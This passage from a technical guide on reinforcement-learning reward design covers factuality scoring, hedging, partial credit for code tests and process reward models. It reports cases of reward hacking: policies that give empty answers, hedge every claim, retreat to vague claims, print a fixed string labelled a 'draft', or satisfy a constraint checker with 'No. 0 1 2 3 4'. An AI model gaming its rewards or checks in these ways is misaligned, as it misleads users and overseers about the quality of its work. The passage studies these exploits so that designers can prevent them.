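|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, eight true | 0.80 | 8 | 2.0 |
| One safe claim | 1.00 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Only the eight true claims | 1.00 | 8 | 3.2 |
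| The ten, plus twenty guesses, half of them right | 0.60 | 18 | 0.0 |
| The ten, plus twenty true but irrelevant facts | 0.93 | 28 | 10.0 |

The threshold reward ranks the first four answers sensibly, but the last row shows that it still needs a separate check for relevance.

Verifier errors shift the confidence at which the model should include a claim. If the verifier accepts only 80% of true claims and no false ones, a claim with probability $p$ of being true passes with probability $0.8p$. At $t = 0.6$, the model then does best by leaving out any claim it is less than 75% sure of. The threshold has no effect on GRPO when every response in a group makes the same number of claims, because the same total penalty is then subtracted from each response's reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

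Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models with this rule at $t = 0.6$. Any response that failed automated checks on format, relevance and similar requirements scored −1 instead. A fixed penalty can backfire, because a response with four true claims and six false ones scores −2, which is lower than the score for breaking the format. At $t = 1$, true claims score 0 and false ones score −1, so no claim can raise the total. As expected, the model became conservative at that setting and covered fewer relevant facts.

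### A confidence for each claim

If the model states a confidence for each claim, the designer could apply RLCR's reward to every claim and add the results. As with a list of candidates, each claim with an honestly stated confidence then adds $p^2$ on average. The candidates' probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but the probabilities of the claims in a long answer can. A hundred claims, each with a 30% chance of being correct, earn a total of 9 on average, which is more than eight certain claims earn.

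Subtracting $t^2$ from each claim's reward restores the threshold:

$$R = \sum_i \left[c_i - (q_i-c_i)^2 - t^2\right]$$

An honest claim now adds $p^2 - t^2$ to the score, which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. At $t = 0.6$, the hundred weak claims together lower the score by 27 on average, and the eight certain ones raise it by 5.1.

One of Liu and Wang's experiments used a reward without this property. Each claim received 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise, plus 1 minus the Brier score (the squared error of its stated confidence), minus 0.6. If a claim has probability $p$ of being true and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the claim receives $p^2 + 0.4$ on average, so even a claim that is certain to be false receives 0.4 if the model gives it zero confidence. They report a different failure, in which about 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9. They attribute it partly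 to GRPO comparing whole responses, where differences in which claims were true outweighed differences in how well the confidences matched the claims' correctness.

They addressed this by training confidence separately. They showed the model pairs of responses that made the same claims with different confidences, and trained it to prefer the response whose confidences were more accurate. They then applied the threshold reward only to the words of the claims. On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke errors, the probability that a true claim had a higher confidence than a false one was 0.67, against 0.62 for the best version trained jointly. Accuracy was almost the same, at 84.4% and 83.9%.

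A program then removed every claim with a confidence below 0.8. On biographies, evidence supported 65.9% of the remaining claims, compared with 45.7% of the original model's claims. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the trained model listed its own claims while VeriScore extracted the original model's.

### Graded or all-or-nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward instead of adding up claims. A language model reads the whole response alongside retrieved web pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Claims the pages don't mention are allowed.

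The researchers compared this with a graded reward based on VeriScore. WildHallucinations, one of their tests, has questions about a wide range of real people, places and things, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval measures general usefulness by having a language model compare responses with those of a reference model.

| Model and test | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
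| Qwen3-8B, false claims in biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, false claims on WildHallucinations | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, false claims in biographies | 81.9% | 61.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, false claims on WildHallucinations | 50.5% | 32.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval score | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |

The binary reward reduced false claims more than the VeriScore reward did in biographies, but on WildHallucinations the two performed almost equally for the larger model. That model's AlpacaEval score fell by 22.8% with the VeriScore reward and by 1.4% with the binary one. The smaller model's score fell by only about 8% with the VeriScore reward.

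On its own, the binary reward favours saying very little. An answer with ten independent claims, each 80% likely to be true, has an 11% chance of containing no errors. "I don't know" earns the full reward, so by the threshold formula for abstention the model should answer only when it is certain. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model counteracted this incentive. When the penalty was weak, the policy exploited the reward by giving short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. The trained Qwen3-8B wrote biographies with an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but nearly as many were correct (8.6 against 8.8).

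When Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward by setting a pass mark of 0.5, the model still became less useful, so the binary format doesn't fully explain the result. Judging the response as a whole and looking for contradictions instead of support may matter as much.

### The case for graded rewards

The VeriScore reward in that comparison appears to have lacked a term for relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had already found that a graded reward needs one. For an answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$, their reward is

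$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, W$$

where $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to the share of supported claims, but the extra 1 lowers the score of very short answers. A single true claim gets 0.50, while ten claims with eight true get 0.73. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

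The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, and the last column shows how often a language model rated the trained model's answers above the original's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
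| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only the share of correct claims and the level of detail gave the best factual scores but the least useful answers. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term removed most of this padding and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

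Later comparisons do not clearly favor either reward. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, retrained four models with the VeriScore and binary rewards separately. On a score that combines the share and number of true claims, the two rewards produced results within 0.7 points of each other on every model. Both raised Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to about 68, but neither raised the scores of the two smaller Qwen3 models much.

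Luo and colleagues got better results from calibration-aware generation. They trained models by imitation to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and then write the answer mainly from the reliable steps. Llama-3.1-8B reached 71.8 with this method. As with Liu and Wang's method, doubtful facts can appear in the reasoning without appearing in the answer.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including the graded reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and none fully matched its published results. Their run of the graded reward used only a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence against the method. They also found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, even with the relevance term included. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with this reward. That was at the low end of the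 range for methods that produced long answers, so the reward may score padding higher without having caused more of it.

A designer can also specify what an answer should contain. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each training question a list of key points and measured how many the answer covered. They compared this with an all-or-nothing reward that was stricter than the one above, because a single unsupported sentence failed an answer. The results below are for Qwen3-4B.

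| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| All-or-nothing support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| 50% support, 40% key points, 10% relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Only the mixed reward improved both support and coverage, and it did so for a second model too. With this reward, nearly three quarters of Qwen's answers still had at least one unsupported sentence.

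### Turning "probably" into a number

All these rewards treat a claim as either asserted or absent. To account for a hedge such as "probably", a designer can assign the word a probability and score that probability like a stated confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a lexicon that gives each hedging phrase a distribution of perceived confidences, estimated by a group of language models.

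Suppose "almost certainly" means 93%, "probably" means 75% and "the chances are about even" means 50%. Under the Brier score, the best phrase has the value closest to the true probability. The model should therefore write "probably" when its chance of being right is between 62.5% and 84%.

Readers can interpret the same phrase differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials involved, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He recounted this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which proposed fixed meanings like the three above.

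The score can account for such disagreement. If readers' interpretations of a phrase have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the Brier penalty averaged over readers is

$$p(1-p) + (m-p)^2 + v$$

The last term penalises ambiguous phrases. If interpretations of a phrase have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the term adds a penalty of 0.04, which favours clearer phrases.

A claim that begins "Some studies suggest" is harder to score because it asserts both that the studies exist and that their conclusion may be true. A verifier that checks only whether the studies exist will accept almost any health claim, since someone has usually published a study in its favour. The designer should treat the studies' existence as an ordinary fact to check, and score the conclusion separately at the confidence the phrase conveys.

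### Training models to hedge in words

Few researchers have trained models to do this. The 2025 survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* found that 61% of methods for expressing uncertainty used numbers, and only 19% considered working hedges naturally into the answer. Most relied on prompting, and only a few used reinforcement learning.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues rewarded a model for its passage's effect on a reader instead of scoring the wording. A simulated reader used the passage to estimate the probabilities of answers to a related question, and the reward depended on how accurate those probabilities were. The trained Llama 2 7B led readers to better-calibrated answers than models trained only for factuality, with comparable accuracy. This approach needs no lexicon of hedging phrases, and it gives the model little reason to be vague,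 because a vague passage doesn't help the reader answer the question.

In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained models to prefer answers that a simulated listener would accept when right and reject when wrong. People then accepted 47% fewer of the wrong answers and about as many of the right ones.

Hedges help only if they mark the outputs that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how hedges affected people's willingness to accept an AI system's output. When the researchers hedged exactly the wrong outputs, acceptance of those outputs fell from 59% to 34%. When the hedges followed the system's own uncertainty, acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points on the errors it flagged and by 18 points on correct outputs, but neither change was statistically significant.

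### Hedging everything

If a grader excuses hedged false claims but gives hedged true claims full credit, the best strategy is to hedge every claim. In the ten-claim answer, adding "possibly" to every claim would raise the score from 80% to 100%.

Scoring the hedge as a probability removes this incentive. If "possibly" means 30%, using it for a claim that is 95% likely to be true gives an average Brier penalty of 0.47, compared with about 0.05 for "almost certainly". As with numerical confidences, a low calibration error doesn't rule out the problem. If "probably" means 75%, a model could write it before every claim, be right 75% of the time, and have no calibration error. A designer should also check whether hedged claims are wrong more often than plain ones.

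*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) dealt with this exploit in training a model to write image captions. Phrases such as "might be" and "A or B" could reduce the number of outright errors, so the judge counted a hedge as an error when the image was clear. A second penalty multiplied the reward by

$$\exp\left(-c \cdot \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\right)$$

where $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of hedging phrases, $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that depends on length, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. There were 0.89 hedging phrases per 100 words with this penalty and 1.75 without it. False details per caption barely changed (1.52 against 1.60). The penalty doesn't distinguish justified hedges from unjustified ones, so it suits captions of clear images better than answers to questions that are open to doubt.

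### Retreating to vaguer claims

A model can also avoid penalties by making less specific claims. A worked example in Liu and Wang's training prompt, about the police shooting that preceded the Haymarket riot of 1886 in Chicago, gives 40% confidence to the claim that police killed two demonstrators and 95% to the claim that they killed several. At $t = 0.6$, the exact claim would lose 0.20 on average and the vague one would gain 0.35. The vaguer claim is the better choice here because the exact number is uncertain.

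But the same rule favours vagueness even when the model could give the exact answer. An exact claim can never be more likely to be true than a vaguer one that follows from it. If the model's confidence is 90% for the exact number and 99% for there having been several deaths, the exact claim scores 0.30 and the vague one 0.39. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this in their VeriScore-trained model, which drifted towards high-level, trivially true statements.

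A designer can counter this by multiplying each claim's reward by a weight for how informative the claim is. If the vague claim has a weight of 0.3, its reward is 0.12 when the model is 99% sure of it, so the exact claim at 90% is now the better choice. When the model is only 40% sure of the exact number, the vague claim still has the higher reward, at about 0.11 compared with −0.20 for the exact claim.

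The verifier should also give credit only once for claims that follow from each other. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) shows that there is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" yields one claim about each state, but an extractor could also produce "California exists". Any reward that adds up claims gives trivial claims like this as much credit as the important ones.

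### Qualifiers that disappear before scoring

None of this works if the program that extracts the claims drops the qualifiers. The table shows three ways of treating "She was probably born in Warsaw", using the reward with $t^2$ subtracted, $t = 0.6$, and "probably" taken to mean a 75% probability.

| Treatment of "probably" | Reward if true | Reward if false | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
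| Extractor deletes the word | 0.64 | −1.36 | Hedging makes no difference |
| Extractor skips the whole claim | 0 | 0 | Hedge any claim that might lose points |
| Extractor keeps it as 75% | 0.58 | −0.92 | Hedge when about 75% sure |

In the second case, the user still reads the doubtful claim, but the verifier never checks it. Conditions can disappear in the same way, so "40 minutes if the drain is open" becomes "40 minutes".

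*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* sets the useful standard that each extracted claim should keep the meaning it had in context. *TriQua* (2026) stores each fact as a three-part statement with its qualifiers attached, which could help meet that standard. Before training, a designer can test an extractor by running it on pairs of answers that differ only in their qualifiers. If "She was born in Warsaw" and "She was probably born in Warsaw" get the same score, the reward can't teach a model when to hedge.

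## Giving credit for parts of the result

Scoring a long answer takes a search and a language model's judgment for every claim, but an ordinary program can check parts of some results. It can run code on each unit test's input and compare the output with a known answer, check whether a response stays within a stated word limit, or measure how close a number or formula is to the answer key. A designer can use any of these checks to give partial credit without a language model judge.

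A program's pass rate, the share of tests it passes, can be a misleading measure of how close the program is to correct. Suppose the task is to write a program that calculates how long a tank takes to fill, and 18 of its 20 tests use small tanks while the other two use huge reservoirs. One program simulates the filling second by second, so it passes the 18 tests with small tanks but runs out of time on the other two. Another program correctly divides the capacity by the net inflow but prints seconds instead of minutes, so it fails every test. The simulation has a pass rate of 0.9 and the division has a pass rate of 0, although the simulation needs a new method and the division needs only a change of units.

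### Groups with no full success

Under a binary reward, both programs score zero, and a GRPO group in which every program scores zero gives no learning signal. Larger groups make this less common, but even with groups of 16, a policy that solves a problem 1% of the time fails every attempt in 85% of its groups.

Partial credit makes many of these groups usable. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, says that training discarded only a third as much data when the company tried using the pass rate as the reward. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained models to write formal specifications of programs and rewarded them in stages, starting with 0.1 for a response that had too few tests. With these rewards, most groups without a full success still contributed to the update.

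The case for partial credit is strongest when the model never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of artificial programming problems that the starting model never solved, however many times it tried. Rewards stayed near zero for a long time, and then accuracy climbed abruptly to almost 100%. A warm-up phase with a denser reward helped make this possible.

### Pass rate against a full pass

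More usable groups do not guarantee a better model. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding the pass rate with giving a binary reward for passing every test. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others. They used GRPO for all three models and also RLOO for one. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

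The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one attempt and with at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model and algorithm | Binary, 1 attempt | Pass rate, 1 attempt | Binary, 16 attempts | Pass rate, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
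| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the main run, with the DeepSeek model and GRPO, training progressed faster at first with the pass-rate reward, but training with the binary reward caught up. The early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards enlarges the advantages of partial successes when full ones are scarce.

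The final gaps are small for a test of this size. In the main run, the binary-trained model solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate model missed, and missed 8 that the pass-rate model solved, a split that chance could easily produce. Still, the pass-rate models scored lower with 16 attempts in all four comparisons. Partial credit also didn't lead the model to solve a new set of problems, since on 97% of the training problems, the two models from the main run either both succeeded or both failed.

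### Why the extra detail did not help

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass all the tests or none, which would make the pass rate almost binary. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained three or more different values, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups passed some but not all of the tests.

They say this is because the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. One problem asked for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. A program that multiplied all the entries together and then divided passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it too slow. Another program was closer to the right method but had a logical error, so it passed fewer tests and got a lower advantage.

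Suppose three of eight tank programs simulate the filling and score 0.9, while the program that prints seconds and four worthless ones score 0. GRPO gives the simulations an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77, so training makes the slow method more likely and the right method less likely.

To see how common this is, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which all 16 sampled programs had failed and asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each program with a correct one. It separated programs that needed small repairs from those that used a wrong or slow method or merely suited the tests. Both kinds appeared among the 16 programs for 318 of the problems. In 36.5% of these 318 cases, the best program with a bad method passed more tests than the best repairable one. For 57.4% of all 392 problems, training would have encouraged at least one bad method and discouraged at least one repairable program.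 The 57.4% figure depends on the judge, since other prompts and a different judging model gave values as low as 21.5%. The 36.5% figure varied less, staying between 28.8% and 37.4%.

They also measured the effect on learning directly, by checking whether one small update from each of these groups made a known correct program more likely. Its probability barely changed, because some of the sampled programs pushed it up and others pushed it down, and these effects largely cancelled. When the researchers added a correct program to the group, the update moved clearly in the right direction under either reward. Testing a single update could miss slower progress, but the result is consistent with the final scores.

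Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, identify another cause, the large number of easy tests. They used Qwen3-8B on TACO, a set of programming problems. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that the untrained model already passed each of them over 80% of the time. A program's reward then rises above the group's average mainly because it passes a few more easy tests than the others, and passing a hard test adds little. In their experiments too, the plain pass rate left fewer groups without a signal than a binary reward did, but it led to worse final performance.

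### How a mediocre response can stall training

Partial credit can slow learning even if it ranks every response correctly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). In each small step of training, the push on a response equals its probability multiplied by its advantage (here, its reward minus the policy's average reward). A common response with a modest advantage can therefore get a much stronger push than a rare one with a large advantage.

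Suppose a policy writes one mediocre program (reward 0.5) 20% of the time, the correct program (reward 1) 0.1% of the time, and many different worthless programs (reward 0) the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.101. The push on the mediocre program is 0.2 × 0.399, or about 0.08. The push on the correct one is 0.001 × 0.899, or about 0.0009, roughly 90 times weaker. Because probabilities must add up to one, the correct program becomes even rarer as the mediocre one becomes more common.

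Once the policy writes the mediocre program almost every time, its average reward is close to 0.5. The mediocre program's advantage is then close to zero, the correct program almost never appears, and training nearly stops. According to the theorem, reaching the best response can take arbitrarily longer than it would if the mediocre program received the lowest possible score, if the best response is rare enough at the start.

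The proof assumes a single prompt, exact average updates, and responses that have nothing in common. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, making it more likely can also make the best one more likely, and the delay may not occur. If making the mediocre response more likely makes the best one less likely, the policy may never reach the best response. This agrees with the distinction Li and colleagues draw, since giving credit to a program that needs a small repair is safer than giving credit to one that uses the wrong method.

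The assumption of exact updates also favours the binary reward. An exact update includes the correct program at every step, however rare it is, but a group of 16 samples would include it only about 1.6% of the time. Simulations with sampled responses stalled similarly, but a designer still has to weigh the risk of stalling under partial credit against the risk of getting no signal under a binary reward.

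Shang and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on requests with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with the binary reward. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work well.

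Once every response in a group meets the easy constraint, the two rewards produce identical advantages under GRPO. Any lasting harm must therefore begin earlier, while the model is still learning the easy constraint, if responses that meet the hard one become too rare to appear in a group.

However, the starting rates alone do not determine the outcome. In some of their other runs, one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, yet the model quickly learned both with partial credit and failed to learn them with the binary reward.

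### Meeting constraints without answering

A response can meet every constraint and still be useless. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the constraint checker gave it full marks.

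Training can make this worse. The researchers rewarded models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters for the share of constraints they met. Across five setups, average compliance on IFBench, a test of such constraints, rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol on a ten-point scale, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Rewarding only responses that meet every constraint would not fix this, because that reward also doesn't check whether the response answers the request.

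Their remedy, CALIF, compares the response with two answers that the original model wrote, one with the constraints and one without. It measures how probable each of the three texts is given the request without the constraints. A response that meets at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1 if its probability lies between those of the two answers, and any response above that range gets nothing. The upper limit matters because rewarding probability directly led the model to repeat phrases. With CALIF, compliance rose to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as the original one, and quality stayed at 4.59.

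### Weighting the tests and warming up

If easy tests dominate the pass rate, an obvious fix is to give hard tests more weight. Li and colleagues tried this with the DeepSeek model and GRPO, and the model did no better than with the plain pass rate, solving 40.4% of the problems in one attempt and 55.3% in 16. They based their weights on a method from Xiaomi that had not been published in full, so their version may have differed from the original.

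Wang and colleagues argue that difficulty weights alone can't overcome a large majority of easy tests. Their method, VeRPO, also divides each test's weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate. In the tank task, the 18 small tanks together would then count for no more than the two reservoirs, and the simulation would earn less than half of the available credit instead of 90%. VeRPO also adds a separate reward for passing every test. VeRPO beat the binary and learned rewards in their comparison by up to 8.83 percentage points, although part of that gain may come from combining the separate reward with partial credit.

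Programming contests have long grouped tests in a similar way. Hugging Face's *Open R1* explains that problems in the International Olympiad in Informatics have subtasks, each of which earns marks only if a program passes all its tests. Within a subtask, passing many easy tests therefore can't make up for failing a few hard ones. But contestants often aim for an easier subtask instead of the full problem, and a policy could learn to do the same.

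Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, ran the tests in order and squared the share passed before the first failure:

$$R = \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests and $k$ is the number passed before the first failure. Squaring makes later tests worth more, so with 20 tests, the first adds 0.0025 to the reward and the last adds 0.0975. The reward also depends heavily on the order of the tests. The simulated tank earns 0.81 if the two reservoirs come last and nothing if one of them comes first.

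The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-2507 to solve contest problems and to revise its own earlier attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on two versions of LiveCodeBench.

| Reward | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| Binary | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Linear | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Squared | 70.4 | 61.6 |

These results favour partial credit much more than those of Li and colleagues do, possibly because full successes were rarer in training. The binary reward hardly improved the model, as one would expect if many groups had no success to learn from. Fu and colleagues also say that the model rarely repaired a failed program without an error message. Stopping at the first failed test may also have helped, because a program then can't make up for an early failure by passing many later tests.

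A designer can also use partial credit only at the start of training. Li and colleagues rewarded the pass rate for the first 256 of 768 training steps and then switched to the binary reward. The DeepSeek model solved 40.6% of the problems in one attempt and 57.8% within 16, almost exactly the same as with the binary reward throughout. The warm-up in *RL Grokking Recipe* helped with problems that the model initially never solved, and a model that already succeeds fairly often has less to gain from a warm-up.

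### Distance from the key

When the answer is a number or a position, the program can pay according to how close it is. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026), which trained models to reason about physical tasks, gives full credit for distances below one limit, none beyond another, and a steadily falling amount in between. For distance $d$ and limits $a$ and $b$, the middle part is

$$\frac{b-d}{b-a}$$

When the model has to point to a location, the limits are 40 and 150.

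Grading by closeness works well for pointing tasks, because a robot that reaches slightly to one side of a cup may still grasp it. It is less informative for arithmetic. With limits of 1 and 10 minutes, the tank answer of 45 earns 0.56. An answer of 400, reached by the same sound method but with a misplaced decimal point, earns zero, the same as a random guess far from 40.

The reward can also favour an answer to which the model assigns zero probability. If the model assigns a 50% probability to each of 30 and 40, choosing either earns 0.5 on average, but answering 35 earns 0.56 whichever is correct. A designer can prevent this by making the credit fall more steeply with distance from the correct answer, or by giving credit for closeness only where a near miss is useful.

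*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scores a formula by its distance from the key. It turns both formulas into trees whose nodes are numbers, variables and operations, then counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other and divides by the number of nodes in the key to get $r$. An exact match scores 100. Any other formula scores $60 - 100r$, or zero if that is negative. If the key has ten nodes and the model gets one coefficient wrong, $r$ is 0.1 and the score is 50.

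A correct formula scores 100, while a near miss scores below 60. But the score doesn't show why a coefficient is wrong. If the correct tension in a string is $2mg + 4mv_0^2/l$, an answer with a 2 in place of the 4 could come from an algebra slip or from a misunderstanding of the forces.

Qiu and colleagues used this score to evaluate models, and it ranked them almost exactly as plain accuracy did. It was more precise, however, since 500 problems with partial scores separated the models about as well as 1,500 would have with right-or-wrong marking. The score is therefore useful for evaluating models, but this doesn't show that a model trained on it would learn to get formulas exactly right.

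*SymbolicLM* (2026) does use similar credit in training. Its models search for formulas that fit a dataset, and the reward combines a formula's structural similarity to the key with its numerical accuracy. The reward is zero if the program can't read the formula or if its physical units don't match. For the tank, "capacity times inflow" would earn nothing because its units are wrong, however closely it resembled "capacity divided by inflow".

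### Why some developers refuse partial credit for tests

Luo, Tan and colleagues trained the programming model DeepCoder-14B from a version of DeepSeek-R1, rewarding it only when it passed every sampled test. The aim, according to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, was to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or settling for simple edge cases. When a problem had many tests, the team used the 15 hardest (The Decoder, *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*).

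The model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6%, which shows that a binary reward can work for a model that already solves about half of such problems, but not that partial credit would have done worse. Together AI, which took part in the project, also used a binary reward for its software agent DeepSWE, and its only stated reason was "to keep things simple".

Mistral tried partial credit and rejected it. In a test with a 24-billion-parameter model, 250 steps of training with a reward based on the fraction of tests passed led to a LiveCodeBench score 2% lower than training with a binary reward. *Magistral* suggests that partial rewards may encourage incorrect solutions and vary too much with minor differences between programs.

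*Agnostics* (2025) reports that a model exploited partial credit. The model received a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer, and 1 for a program that passed every test. It learned to call its answer a "draft" and submit a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It solved fewer problems than a model trained without the partial reward.

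A smaller reward might not have prevented this. If some programs in a group earn 0.2 and the rest earn nothing, GRPO's division cancels the size of the reward. Credit for merely running therefore has the most influence when no program in the group is correct. It is safer to reward only parts that a worthless response can't supply. *AuXSpec* does this by counting a test only if it uses something the model has defined, because a test that merely asserts "true" always passes.

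### Choosing by the starting success rate

Before training, a designer can sample the policy many times on each problem and record how often it succeeds fully and how often it achieves each part. For constraints, this means measuring how often the policy satisfies each one and how often it satisfies all of them together. These rates can help the designer choose which reward to try first.

| What the starting policy does | Reward to try first |
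|---|---|
| Succeeds fully in at least 4% of attempts | Binary |
| Rarely succeeds fully, and achieves some parts far more often than others | Binary, with larger groups or easier problems first |
| Rarely succeeds fully, but achieves all the parts about equally often | Partial credit |
| Never succeeds in hundreds of attempts | Partial credit as a warm-up, then binary |

If a policy succeeds 4% of the time, about half of all groups of 16 contain at least one full success. For groups of eight, the success rate has to be 8% to get the same result. Larger groups can make up for a lower rate. At a 1% success rate, 47% of groups of 64 contain at least one success.

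The exceptions that Shang and colleagues found show that starting rates can be misleading, so in the second and third cases it is worth doing a short training run with each reward. The designer should judge both runs by their rate of full success on new problems. In *Agnostics*, the reward earned from partial credit rose faster during training than the reward earned from full success. If that happens while the number of full successes stays flat, the designer should remove the partial credit.

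## Giving credit for reasoning steps

In the tank problem, three correct steps and one wrong division lead to the answer of 45 minutes, but a reward based on the result gives this solution the same score as a guess of 45. Process supervision scores the steps instead, usually with a process reward model (PRM), a neural network that takes a partial solution as input and rates its latest step.

### How people and programs label steps

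*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps. On grade-school problems, training on final answers alone led to about as many wrong answers as training on steps, and it needed fewer labels. The best methods lowered the rate of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. The reduction in faulty reasoning required either step feedback or a reward model that imitated it.

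The next year, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions to competition problems. A PRM trained on these labels chose one of 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The researchers used the PRM only to choose between finished solutions, which is less risky than training a policy on its scores.

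Researchers later looked for cheaper labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) popularised a method that stops a solution after each step, samples many continuations and records how many reach the right answer. The table shows both kinds of label for the tank response, with illustrative success rates.

| Stage | Human label | Continuations that reach 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | n/a | 50% |
| 1. With the drain open, 40 litres a minute flow in and 10 flow out. | Correct | 70% |
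| 2. The tank gains 30 litres a minute. | Correct | 80% |
| 3. The time is 1,200 divided by 30. | Correct | 90% |
| 4. That is 45 minutes. | Wrong | 0% |

The last column measures the chance of matching the answer key, so the first step scores higher for making the same assumption about the drain as the key. If the model instead wrote "the problem doesn't say whether the drain is open", the success rate might fall, even though the remark is true and useful.

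Sampling also takes a lot of compute and gives noisy estimates. Sampling 16 continuations after each of four steps requires 64 extra responses, and an estimate of 80% from 16 samples has a standard error of 10 percentage points, which is as large as the gain from the second step.

Other PRMs learn to find the first error, which here is step 4. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that labels often stop at the first error because it is unclear what counts as a correct step after a mistake.

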